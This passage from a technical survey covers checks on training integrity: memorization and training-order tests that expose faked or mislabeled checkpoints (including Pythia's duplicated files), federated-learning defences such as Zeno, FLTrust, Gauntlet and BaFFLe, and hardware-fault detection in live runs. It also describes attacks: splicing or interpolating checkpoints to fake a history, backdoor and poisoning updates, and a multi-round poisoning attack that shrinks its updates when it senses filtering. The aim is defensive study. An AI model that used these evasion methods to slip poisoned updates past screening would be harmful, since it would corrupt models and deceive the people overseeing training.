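The ratio might also reveal the fault that ATTUNE's first-step loss check missed, in which the program never combines the gradients from different chips. If 64 copies of the model each learn only from their own share of every batch, the saved copy has trained on 1/64 of the data, so $R$ should be close to 0.98. Choi and colleagues simulated dishonest developers, not software faults, so these two examples are predictions from the formulas.

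### Interpolated and joined checkpoints

A developer who wants to fake a training history could blend two real checkpoints, $W_A$ and $W_B$:

$$W(a) = (1-a)\,W_A + a\,W_B,$$

where $a$ rises from 0 to 1. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest of the history with blends of that checkpoint and a final one. By choosing the values of $a$ carefully, they made the held-out loss follow that of a real run so closely that the two curves coincide on the plot.

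These checkpoints would pass every loss test described so far, because their loss equals a recorded value, fits the earlier trend and matches a parallel run. But their memorization scores, calculated from 1% of the data, lacked the usual peaks. A real ninth checkpoint has just trained on segment 9, so its memorization is highest there. A blended checkpoint moves toward the final model's memorization of all segments at once, so its score would not be expected to peak at segment 9.

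Such a carefully chosen $a$ is unlikely to arise by accident. But similar states do arise, because many teams average several late checkpoints to smooth out noise, and a script could save the average under an ordinary step's label. Scoring the last few segments might reveal this. A checkpoint that mixes pieces from neighboring saves would be harder to identify, because most of its weights were trained on nearly all the same data.

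Someone can also fake a training history by joining two real runs. Choi and colleagues took the first nine checkpoints from one GPT-2 run and the later ones from another. After the join, the scores for each new segment looked normal, since the second run had trained on that data. But the model's memory of the earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join, so the test has to include older segments to detect the splice. The distance between successive checkpoints, $\lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert$, also jumped there.

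A restart can accidentally load a checkpoint from a sister run, perhaps because both runs save to the same folder. As shown earlier, the held-out losses of two such runs may differ by only a few thousandths. If the runs shuffled their data differently, they differ much more clearly in how strongly they have memorized specific segments.

### Pythia's mislabeled checkpoints

The duplicated Pythia files mentioned earlier are a real case of checkpoints with the wrong history. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five generations of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Hugging Face website. Each generation has a "standard" model, trained on a text collection called the Pile, and a "deduplicated" one, which is supposed to have trained on a version of the Pile without repeated documents. The first two generations had no visible problems, but the later ones did:

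| Generation | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Every step is a copy of an earlier generation's final checkpoint | The same fault |
| Fourth | Every step has the same weights | No duplicates |
| Fifth | In two file formats, the same fault as in the fourth generation; in a third format, each step is a copy of the deduplicated model at that step | No duplicates |

All of these files contain a working model. Testing the third generation's "step 10,000" would show the loss of a fully trained model, so a test that rejects only high losses would pass it. Comparing its loss with the list of expected losses suggested earlier would expose that file, but the same comparison might not expose the copies of the deduplicated model in the fifth generation, because they have had the right amount of training and should have about the right loss.

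The study behind *Lagged Coupling*, which had found the duplicates by hashing, discarded the affected records and took its measurements from a sound copy.

Hashing finds duplicate checkpoints with the least computation, but it can't show which label is correct. Memorization of the training data can, because it shows when in training a checkpoint was saved. Potts shows the loss of a Pythia model on batches from five points in training. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model had not seen yet. A model trained on a different sequence of batches did not show this ranking.

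A file labeled "step 10,000" has the wrong label if it contains a model that has memorized text first used at step 100,000. Duplicate checkpoints would also be visible, because the jump $\Delta M$ is exactly zero for every example when two successive checkpoints have the same weights.

### Correlating loss with training order

The deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model turned out to have a separate fault that hashing couldn't reveal. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found it with a test that they had designed for another purpose, which was to show that someone's model derives from theirs. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains visible under newer writing.)

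Their test takes a random sample of passages from a run's training data and checks whether the model predicts the later ones better. Let $t_j$ be the position of passage $x_j$ in the training order, $\mu(x_j)$ the probability that the model gives to the passage, and $\mu_0(x_j)$ the probability from an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_j)}{\mu_0(x_j)},\; t_j\right).$$

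Dividing by the reference probability removes much of the variation in how hard the passages are. In the experiments, this reduced the text needed by a factor of about ten.

If the developer shuffled the data at random and the model has nothing to do with that run, any correlation is luck. The probability of a correlation at least as large (the p-value) then follows from

$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

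where $n$ is the number of passages. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a $t$ of 3.2 with 100,000 passages and 10 with a million.

The next table shows results for the standard Pythia models, tested against the order of their own training data using 100,000 64-token passages. The correlations in the last column follow from the p-values.

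| Parameters | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | $10^{-23}$ | 0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | $5\times10^{-62}$ | 0.05 |
| 6.9 billion | $4\times10^{-142}$ | 0.08 |
| 12 billion | $10^{-184}$ | 0.09 |

The signal again grows with model size, this time up to twelve times the size of the largest model that Choi and colleagues tested.

The deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model had a p-value of 0.91 for the order of its documented training data, so there was no sign that it had trained on that data in that order. The p-value for the order of the standard Pile was $10^{-60}$. An earlier release of the model did match its documentation.

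Li checked this by retraining the model from its published starting weights, once on each version of the Pile. In all four configurations of GPUs and batch sizes where Li trained on both versions, the weights ended up closer to the published checkpoint after training on the standard version. In the closest pair, the distances were 2.36 for the standard version and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The configuration affected the distance more than the data did, moving it from 2.36 to 3.75 for the standard version, so comparisons across configurations mean little. As a control, Li repeated the experiment with the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, and the weights ended up closer after training on the deduplicated data, as expected. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive.

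Together, the two quite different sources of evidence make a strong case that the documentation is wrong, but how the error happened is less clear. Li found that the fourth generation's standard weights were nearly identical to the deduplicated model's final weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with only about 0.45 for the separately trained models of the earlier generation. One explanation is that a single run on the standard Pile ended up under both names.

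This would also limit what a memorization test can find. The fifth generation's standard files include copies of the deduplicated model. If that model was trained on the standard Pile, these copies would pass a memorization test against the standard data, and only comparing the two models' hashes would expose them.

### A test that survives alteration

Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted their test to work even after someone modified the model. They applied it to more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, another open family, and obtained p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. In a separate experiment, they tested a Pythia model for the order of its training data before step 70,000. After another 70,000 steps of training, the p-value was still $2\times10^{-66}$.

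This persistence is useful for identifying a model, but it makes the test a poor detector of damage. If the order remains visible after fine-tuning has changed the weights, it will usually remain visible after a chip error has changed a few of them. Three of the fine-tuned Pythia models had p-values above $10^{-5}$, and their loss on the pretraining data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, an increase that a held-out loss test would detect at once.

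A model also takes a few steps to memorize a passage. Potts describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained once on a passage. Its loss on the passage fell from 2.74 to 2.48 over the next 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the remaining 175. A likely reason for the delay is the optimizer's first moment, which spreads the effect of a gradient over several updates. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about 93% of that effect has reached the weights after 25 steps.

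When a program saves a checkpoint, the optimizer's moments still contain part of what the model will learn from the last few batches. This hardly matters for segments of 1,000 steps. For much shorter segments, the sample should leave out the last few dozen steps, or a healthy checkpoint may seem not to have learned from its latest data.

### Why recitation is a bad test

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) shows why a more intuitive test would be unreliable. The test would be to give the model the start of a training passage and see whether it can continue it word for word.

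In one study, researchers chose complex passages that Pythia-1B and a 7-billion-parameter model called Amber had seen only once. At a series of checkpoints, they gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens. The models could not recite most passages at any checkpoint, and they could recite some only at some checkpoints. Pythia-1B's continuations of certain passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not seen those passages again.

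Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They recovered the hidden passages by adding a little random noise to the weights, trying 200 noisy versions and keeping the best. This failed for passages the model had not memorized or had not yet seen, so the noise was revealing real memorization. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not work reliably.

A recitation test would therefore give different results at different checkpoints of a healthy run. The loss is steadier evidence. Duan and colleagues found that it was much lower on latently memorized passages, even while the model could not recite them, than on forgotten or unseen ones. The memorization score uses the loss, so it can detect latently memorized passages.

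In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the ability to recite passages showed no downward trend over tens of thousands of steps, whereas the average scores in Choi and colleagues' experiments declined. The results are compatible because Duan and colleagues tracked rare passages that had been memorized for unusually long, while Choi and colleagues averaged over whole segments, which consist mostly of ordinary passages.

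### The false-alarm objection

Tests of whether a model was trained on a given text are called membership inference, and they are widely considered weak evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can say how often such a test wrongly identifies a text as training data. Measuring this would require training the same model many times without the text. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know the rest of its training data and couldn't afford the training.

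A tempting shortcut is to run the test on other texts that the model certainly never saw and count how often it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this fails:

- **The text may be a special case.** Suppose that half of all training runs happen to produce a model with a low loss on one particular article, without ever training on it. The test is then wrong half the time for this article, yet it may make no errors at all on the comparison texts.
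- **The comparison texts may differ in kind.** Articles from after the model's training cutoff mention new events, so a model may predict older articles better even if it trained on none of them.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a name the author rejected, because many web pages discuss the books.

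Zhang and colleagues do accept a test in which somebody chose the text at random. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and the model later ranks this number among the $k$ likeliest of the billion possible ones. If the model never trained on the article, and the number influenced nothing else in the training data, then each number was equally likely to be the real one. The probability of a wrong conclusion is therefore at most

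$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possibilities. A rank among the top ten million would keep it below 1%.

A training team can meet this condition because it controls the data. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the program hashes the whole dataset together with a short random number, uses the result to shuffle the examples, and holds out the last ones. Every example therefore has the same chance as any other of landing in segment 9, segment 10 or the held-out set, so a checkpoint that was never trained on segment 9 can favor it only by luck.

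Choi and colleagues calculate how much luck this would take. They find the median jump among random examples from the whole run, then draw $n$ examples from the segment and count how many exceed it. For a checkpoint unrelated to the segment, each example has an even chance, so the count $X$ follows a binomial distribution. The p-value for a count of $c$ is

$$P(X\ge c) = \sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-n}.$$

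If 70 of 100 examples exceed the median, this is about 0.00004. Kuditipudi and colleagues' p-values also rest on the random shuffle.

The reply holds only to the extent that the split between training and held-out examples is random. Many runs save mathematics, code or carefully selected text for a final phase. A model improves on that kind of text during the phase, whether or not it has seen a given example, so the held-out examples should be drawn from the data for that phase. If the program shuffles whole documents and then cuts them into pieces, the pieces of one document are not independent, and counting them separately makes the p-value too small. Copies of a text in both the training and held-out sets are less of a problem, because they shrink the difference between the two sets but, with a random split, don't favor either one.

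Zhang and colleagues worry about wrongly concluding that a model trained on a segment. When checking a checkpoint, this error is a miss, because it lets a wrong checkpoint pass. The random split limits how often this happens, but it doesn't limit false alarms, in which a healthy checkpoint shows too little memory of its data. With a small sample, the smallest Pythia model would produce many false alarms late in training. To estimate the false alarm rate, a team has to score healthy checkpoints of a similar model at a similar learning rate.

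### Damage that leaves the memories intact

A checkpoint can have memorized all the right data and still be damaged. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment of a GPT-2 run, and the memorization scores for the declared data looked the same as before, because the test only covers listed examples. The extra text did move the weights further than usual over that segment, and so did adding only 5% more data when that data was computer code. Both checks would probably miss a smaller addition to a few segments. Undeclared data can also get in by accident, when a data loader reads a file it shouldn't.

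Small changes to the weights also go unnoticed, including ones that someone makes to plant a hidden behavior. Duan and colleagues added noise of size 0.002 per weight, which for a billion weights adds up to an error of length $0.002\times\sqrt{10^9} \approx 63$. The best of their 200 noisy copies could still recite passages. In the earlier worked example, an error of length 0.016 in a steep direction was enough to fail a loss test, so memories can survive changes that should make a checkpoint fail.

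Damaged moments pass too, as they do in a loss test.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, is another gap. The attempts don't exist before the run starts, so the program can't shuffle them or set some aside in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their method. A team could still record the attempts and score them afterwards. But each attempt came from an earlier version of the same model, so its text would have been easy for that version to predict even before training on it. The team would also have to choose the held-out attempts at random during the run.

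## Can trusted data screen an update before it changes the model?

The tests so far examine a state that training has already produced. When many machines or outside participants train one model together, each sends an update (a proposed change to the weights) to a server, which can test each update on trusted data before combining them. Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other "clients" train on data they don't share.

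Averaging participants' updates gives no protection, because one participant can dominate the average with a large enough update. Taking the median or removing outliers helps only while most participants are reliable. A server with trusted data can in principle handle a majority of unreliable participants.

### Zeno: does the loss fall?

In the method of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, the server scores each update $u$ by

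$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x-\gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the current list of weights, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $f_r$ the average loss on a small trusted batch. The first two terms measure how far the loss would fall if the server applied this update alone. The last term is a penalty on size, because a large wrong update does more harm than a small one.

Each training step then runs as follows:

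1. The server waits for the updates from all $m$ workers.
2. It draws a new trusted batch. Since the updates have already arrived, no worker can tailor its update to this batch.
3. It scores every update on the batch and ranks them.
4. It discards the $b$ lowest and applies the average of the rest.

The server has no fixed score threshold, so it discards $b$ updates even when all of them are sound. If $b$ is at least the number of faulty workers, any faulty update the server keeps scored at least as well as some sound one.

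Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 workers and a trusted batch of only four images. In one test, the faulty workers all sent the same gradient with its sign flipped. With 12 faulty workers, Zeno was the only method tested that avoided catastrophic divergence, though it learned more slowly than a fault-free run. With eight faulty workers, plain averaging also did well, because the flipped gradients had a normal length and the correct ones outnumbered them.

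Scoring took 84 forward passes on single images per step, less work than one worker's training on its batch of 100.

### FLTrust: does the update point the right way?

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data to calculate a reference update. The server trains a copy of the current model on a small "root" dataset, just as a client would on its own data, and obtains $g_0$. It then compares each client's update $g_i$ with $g_0$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

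$$c_i = \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}, \qquad T_i = \max(0,c_i).$$

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The weight $T_i$ is therefore zero for any update that points more than 90° away from the reference. The server gives the remaining updates the length of $g_0$ and averages them by weight:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

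Rescaling prevents an attacker from dominating the average with a huge update. It also lengthens short updates, on the assumption that these more often come from honest clients.

If no update has a positive cosine, the formula divides by zero. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies FLTrust to fine-tuning with 1,000 trusted images and has the server use $g_0$ itself when this happens.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, usually with 100 root examples and 20% malicious clients. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

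| Attack | Plain averaging | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 25% | 18% |
| Wrong labels in the clients' data | 21% | 45% | 18% |
| Optimized against median-type rules | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Optimized against FLTrust | 90% | 82% | 20% |

The root data alone are too few to train a good model. On handwritten digits, training only on them gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Without the cut-off at zero, FLTrust's error rate was 28% even when nobody attacked.

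Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the final error for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes root data from the same distribution as the clients' data and a loss surface with a single valley, which neural networks do not have.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and its loss on all data is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. The second weight matters only for computer code. The trusted batch contains no code, so the trusted loss is $\frac{1}{2}w_1^2$ and FLTrust's reference is $(1,0)$. The table lists every update as a gradient, which the server subtracts. It uses $\gamma=0.1$ and $\rho=0.0005$, the values from the Zeno experiments.

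| Update | Change in full loss if applied alone | Zeno score | FLTrust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: $(1,1)$ | −0.190 | 0.094 | 0.71 |
| Sign-flipped: $(-1,-1)$ | +0.210 | −0.106 | 0 |
| Small and harmful: $(0.2,-0.4)$ | +0.021 | 0.020 | 0.45 |

Both methods reject the sign-flipped update, if Zeno discards one of the three updates. Both accept the small harmful update because it slightly improves the first weight, and the trusted batch does not test the second weight, which it damages. With Zeno, the full loss then falls by 0.088 instead of 0.190. With FLTrust, it falls by 0.067 instead of 0.136, partly because rescaling more than doubles the length of the harmful update.

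If Zeno discarded two updates, it would remove the harmful one too. But an attacker could send $(1.2,-1.4)$, which scores 0.111, better than the honest update, yet raises the full loss by 0.037.

If the trusted batch also included code, so that the trusted loss equaled the full loss, the small harmful update would get a negative Zeno score and an FLTrust weight of zero. Zeno would still accept this update if it discarded only one, because the sign-flipped update ranks lower.

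### Gauntlet: did the participant do its own work?

Participants who are paid for their updates can also cheat by copying someone else's. A copied update lowers the loss as much as the original, so a loss test would reward it. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) presents Gauntlet, which is designed for this situation. Gauntlet lets anyone on the internet join the training of a language model without approval, and pays participants in digital tokens.

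A machine called the validator measures how much participant $p$'s update $\Delta_p$ would lower the loss on some data $D$:

$$I_p(D) = L(\theta,D) - L\big(\theta-\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_p),D\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared model. The sign function moves every weight by the same small amount $\beta$, up or down. (The printed formula omits it, but the accompanying text and pseudocode include it.)

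Each participant must train on data assigned to it for that round. The validator calculates $I_p$ on a sample of the assigned data and on random training data, and keeps a running score:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow a\,\mu_p + (1-a)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(I_p(D_{\text{assigned}})-I_p(D_{\text{random}})\big),$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. This is close to the jump in memorization score described earlier, measured for a single update. If the update helps more on the assigned data in 90% of rounds, $\mu_p$ settles around 0.8. For a participant who ignores the assigned data, either sign is equally likely and $\mu_p$ stays near 0.

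To check that participants are in step with the shared model, Gauntlet has each one send two values from every weight tensor. With $N$ values in total and a learning rate $\alpha$, the validator computes

$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}}-\theta_i^{\text{participant}}\right|.$$

A score above 3 counts as a failure, and each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75. Every update to the shared model moves each weight by exactly $\alpha$, so the score is roughly the number of missed updates, or lower if those updates partly cancel. If their signs were random, a participant would have to miss about 14 updates to reach an average score of 3. With so few values, the check also has almost no chance of finding a single corrupted weight.

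The loss improvements varied too much between rounds for Lidin and colleagues to use them directly. Participants' rankings within each round were more consistent, so the validator turns them into a long-term, chess-style rating and multiplies that rating by $\mu_p$. The 15 participants with the highest results contribute to the next update, each with equal weight and length. In a simulation, the rating soon distinguished an ordinary participant from one that was three rounds behind and from one that processed twice as much data.

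The live run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a conventionally trained model. This is evidence that open participation can work, but we can't calculate a detection rate from the run because nobody knows how many bad updates people sent.

Validators could score only five participants per round. Even if they scored just the 15 contributors, each would be scored only once every three rounds on average, so a bad update can enter the model before its sender loses rank. Scaling all contributions to the same length limits the damage such an update can do.

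Gauntlet has since worked at a much larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by at least 70 participants over the course of the run. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At most 20 could contribute per round, so a rejected update was not necessarily bad. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's older Llama 2 70B. The main results include no test with deliberately planted bad updates.

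*SENTINEL* (2026) does test planted attacks, on a different kind of decentralized training in which each machine holds only some of a language model's layers. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, its checks caught strong attacks more often than weak ones, which sometimes went undetected.

In some decentralized training, participants share no updates to screen. In the reinforcement learning setup of *Hail to the Thief* (2025), they exchange texts written by their models, and each trains its own copy on them, so the texts need checking instead.

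### BaFFLe: are the errors in the usual places?

As in the earlier rare-language example, an average can hide damage to one category. If the error rate for one of ten equally common classes rises by 20 percentage points, the overall error rate rises by only 2 points. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports ordinary swings of 2 to 3 points per round in its federated training, so a server that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss the damage.

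*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) compares errors class by class. It tests the whole updated model, so the server never needs to see individual clients' updates, which could reveal private data.

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model and sends it to ten randomly chosen clients, along with recently accepted models.
2. Each client runs these models on its own labeled data. For every class, it calculates how two error rates change from one model to the next: the share of examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this label.
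3. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per model change. The client measures how isolated the latest set is from those of recent rounds, and votes to reject the candidate if it is more isolated than usual.
4. If at least five clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and keeps the previous model.

Andreina and colleagues tested this against a backdoor, a hidden behavior planted by an attacker, that made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the checking clients had such images. When the clients compared about 20 earlier models and the server also voted, BaFFLe missed no attacks and rejected 3% to 4% of sound updates. The server alone, with its single dataset, rejected 11% to 19% of them. Backdoors that leave the results on trusted data unchanged are a separate problem, discussed later.

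The perfect detection rate is based on at most 15 attacks in each configuration. A method that misses 18% of attacks would still catch all 15 about one time in 20. When the attackers adjusted their update beforehand to look normal on their own data, the clients and server together still caught every attempt. The server alone missed a third of the attempts in two of the three configurations.

On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, BaFFLe missed every attack when it compared about ten earlier models but caught every attack when it compared about 20.

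Per-class tests are still in use. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) adds a per-class test because attacks on just one of 16 radio channels were hard to recognize from the updates alone. Some attacks got through in the early rounds, when honest clients' models differed widely.

### Small trusted batches

One update changes the loss very little, so a harmful update can look helpful by chance when it is tested on few trusted examples. Suppose a harmful update raises the loss by 0.001 on average, and its effect on individual examples has a standard deviation of 0.01. With four examples, the standard error is 0.005, and the update appears to lower the loss 42% of the time. With 1,000 examples, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

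Zeno could work with four images because the faults in its tests were blatant. It also scores all updates on the same images, so much of the noise cancels in the ranking, as in a paired comparison. Xie and colleagues argue that even one example is enough in theory, but their proof seems to have a gap. It assumes that the trusted batch is independent of the average the server applies, even though the server used that batch to choose which updates to average. The server may have chosen some updates only because they happened to suit those few examples.

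### Trusted data unlike the participants' data

Cao and colleagues measured how well FLTrust works with unrepresentative root data by drawing an increasing share of that data from a single class. On CIFAR-10, a representative set has 10% from each class.

| Share of root data from one class | Error without an attack | Error under the attack optimized against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
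| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

At 60%, the model looks almost normal until someone attacks it. A team that tested its root data only in fault-free training would probably miss the weakness. *XFED* (2026) found the same tendency on a dataset of customer purchases.

Mismatched data also cause false alarms. If one hospital treats mostly children, its honest update may lower accuracy on a trusted set of adult patients. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) therefore doesn't require every update to improve accuracy on its 1,000 trusted examples. With $g_i$ now standing for the change in accuracy that update $i$ causes, it compares $g_i$ with the median $m$ of all changes in that round, and measures the usual spread by

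$$s = 1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_i|g_i-m|.$$

The constant makes $s$ equal to the standard deviation when the changes are normally distributed. But this approach again relies on the other participants, since a bad majority would shift the median.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that trusted data can help even if it is unlike the clients' data. In its method, the server filters updates and also trains the model on its own small dataset. Accuracy improved significantly even with such data, and in some cases when more than half the clients were malicious. The extra training may account for part of the benefit, so the result doesn't show that screening alone would work as well.

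Wrong labels can defeat screening even when the inputs look right, because the resulting updates are plausible and agree with one another. *FoggyTrust* (2026), which applies FLTrust within groups of ten clients, improved resistance to manipulated updates, but not to wrong labels on two image datasets. Cao and colleagues had more success against wrong labels with up to 100 clients in one pool. The smaller groups may partly explain the difference, since a few misjudged updates have more influence in a group of ten.

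### Small errors that add up

Suppose honest updates vary by $\sigma$ in some direction, and a bad participant adds a push of $0.1\sigma$ in that direction every round. The push can't be distinguished from noise in a single round. Over $k$ rounds, the pushes add up to $0.1k\sigma$, while independent noise grows as $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$. After 1,600 rounds, the total push is $160\sigma$ and the noise is about $40\sigma$.

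Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this is a basic limit for rules that ignore which participant sent which update in earlier rounds. If a fraction $\delta$ of participants are bad, such rules can't guarantee a final error below the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss. The flatter the loss, the further the pushes can carry the weights. The proof assumes that the server has no trusted data, so it does not directly cover Zeno or FLTrust. But both judge each round afresh, and a harmful push that passes their test once can pass it again.

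*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024; a different Xie from the author of Zeno) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses up or down for each weight, then keeps pushing the weights in those directions. If the model's movement over the past 50 rounds doesn't match these directions better than chance, the server has probably been filtering out the attacker's updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

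With one fake client for every five genuine ones, the attack raised the error rate by at least 15.8 percentage points on all five datasets and against all nine methods tested, including FLTrust. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and method, the final model did no better than about random guessing. Earlier attacks were weaker partly because they kept changing direction and undid their own effects.

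As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each participant send a running average of its gradients, like Adam's first moment. With $\beta_1=0.9$, averaging reduces pure noise to about $0.23\sigma$, as calculated earlier, but leaves a steady push at its full size, so the ratio of push to noise rises more than fourfold. Gauntlet's long-term ratings also use history, but a participant whose updates lower the loss on the validator's data could still earn a good rating while doing harm elsewhere.

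BaFFLe keeps earlier models, but it compares each new change with recent changes, so if every change is slightly harmful, slight harm becomes normal. A server could also compare the current model with one from a thousand rounds earlier, class by class or domain by domain. A decline in one domain over that many rounds would be hard to explain as noise.

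## How can a live run be checked while it trains?

When one company owns every machine in a training run, it has little reason to expect deliberately bad updates, but any of its thousands of chips may make calculation errors. One check is to periodically run a trusted batch on each chip and compare the result with the known answer. This finds badly broken chips, but a chip that rarely makes errors will usually pass.

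### Why a faulty chip can pass a fixed test

Many chip faults affect only certain numbers. Zheng and colleagues multiplied matrices on three defective GPUs, varying the size of the values in the matrices. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs gave wrong results at every size, and the third only within certain ranges. Running a trusted batch repeatedly would never reveal the third GPU's fault if the batch's values were outside those ranges.

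Whether a check catches a fault can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues found that four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication still computed bfloat16 products correctly and made errors only in other formats, such as 32-bit and 64-bit. A forward pass that multiplies in bfloat16 could therefore look fine on a chip that gets the 32-bit optimizer update wrong.

Even an input that can trigger the fault may not do so every time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run produced a different loss. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of revealing the fault, $k$ runs reveal it with probability

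$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.02$, 149 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Some faults are much rarer. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had originally raised the alarm, the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from 100% on some GPUs to 0.000001% on others. At the lower rate, about 300 million replays would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong result.

The load on the chip also affects how often errors occur. Zheng and colleagues saw fewer errors on two of their GPUs after they added code to record intermediate values, probably because the code changed the timing of the calculation. The role of temperature is less clear. Altenbernd and colleagues list it among the conditions that can make a fault recur, but Zheng and colleagues found no unusual temperatures or clock speeds on their defective GPUs. A fault may still depend on ordinary temperature changes,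 but temperature readings alone would not have identified these GPUs.

The AI company Adept had more success with a fixed test. In 2023, one of its training runs kept producing NaN values, at a different step each time. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the company ran the same deterministic training job separately on every machine until one gave a different result, which took less than 1,000 seconds. In Adept's later experience, faulty machines usually made an error within that time and almost never took longer than 10,000 seconds. At ByteDance, however, Lei and colleagues observed gaps of seconds to days between errors on the same GPU. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

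Checking the run's own calculations is more reliable. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the results have to be compared with a copy that should be identical, a rule that correct programs obey, or a second calculation.

### Comparing replicas

Many runs already contain identical copies of the model. In data-parallel training, each of $K$ machines holds a replica with weights $W$ and optimizer state $s$, and processes its own part $D_i$ of the batch. One step has three stages:

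$$g_i = \nabla L(D_i,W), \qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i, \qquad (W',s') = U(W,s,g).$$

Each machine calculates a gradient $g_i$, the machines average their gradients, and each machine then applies the same update $U$. All machines should therefore end the step with the same weights and optimizer state. Elsen and colleagues had each machine compute a checksum of its weights and optimizer state at regular intervals, and compared the checksums. If one machine makes an error in $U$, its checksum differs from the others.

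Comparing checksums across machines does not catch an error in one machine's gradient, $g_i$. Suppose four machines should each calculate a gradient of 1 for some weight, but one returns 1,001. Every machine receives the average, 251, and makes the same wrong update, so their checksums match.

Elsen and colleagues also saw a stranger pattern, in which a third of the machines had one checksum and the rest had another. So many machines could not have made the same error independently, but a single error can spread when machines average their gradients. To do this, the machines usually form a ring and split the gradient into chunks. Partial sums of each chunk travel around the ring until one machine has the full sum. That machine then passes the sum to its neighbor, and so on until every machine has it. An error during the adding ends up in the full sum and reaches every machine, but an error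 while the finished sum is being passed on reaches only the machines further along, which can leave the group with two different checksums.

This makes it risky to trust the majority. In a ring of nine machines, a finished sum makes eight hops. If the third hop corrupts it, six machines receive the wrong value and only three have the right one, so a vote would throw out the healthy replicas. Elsen and colleagues recommend the safer response of returning to a checkpoint from before the mismatch.

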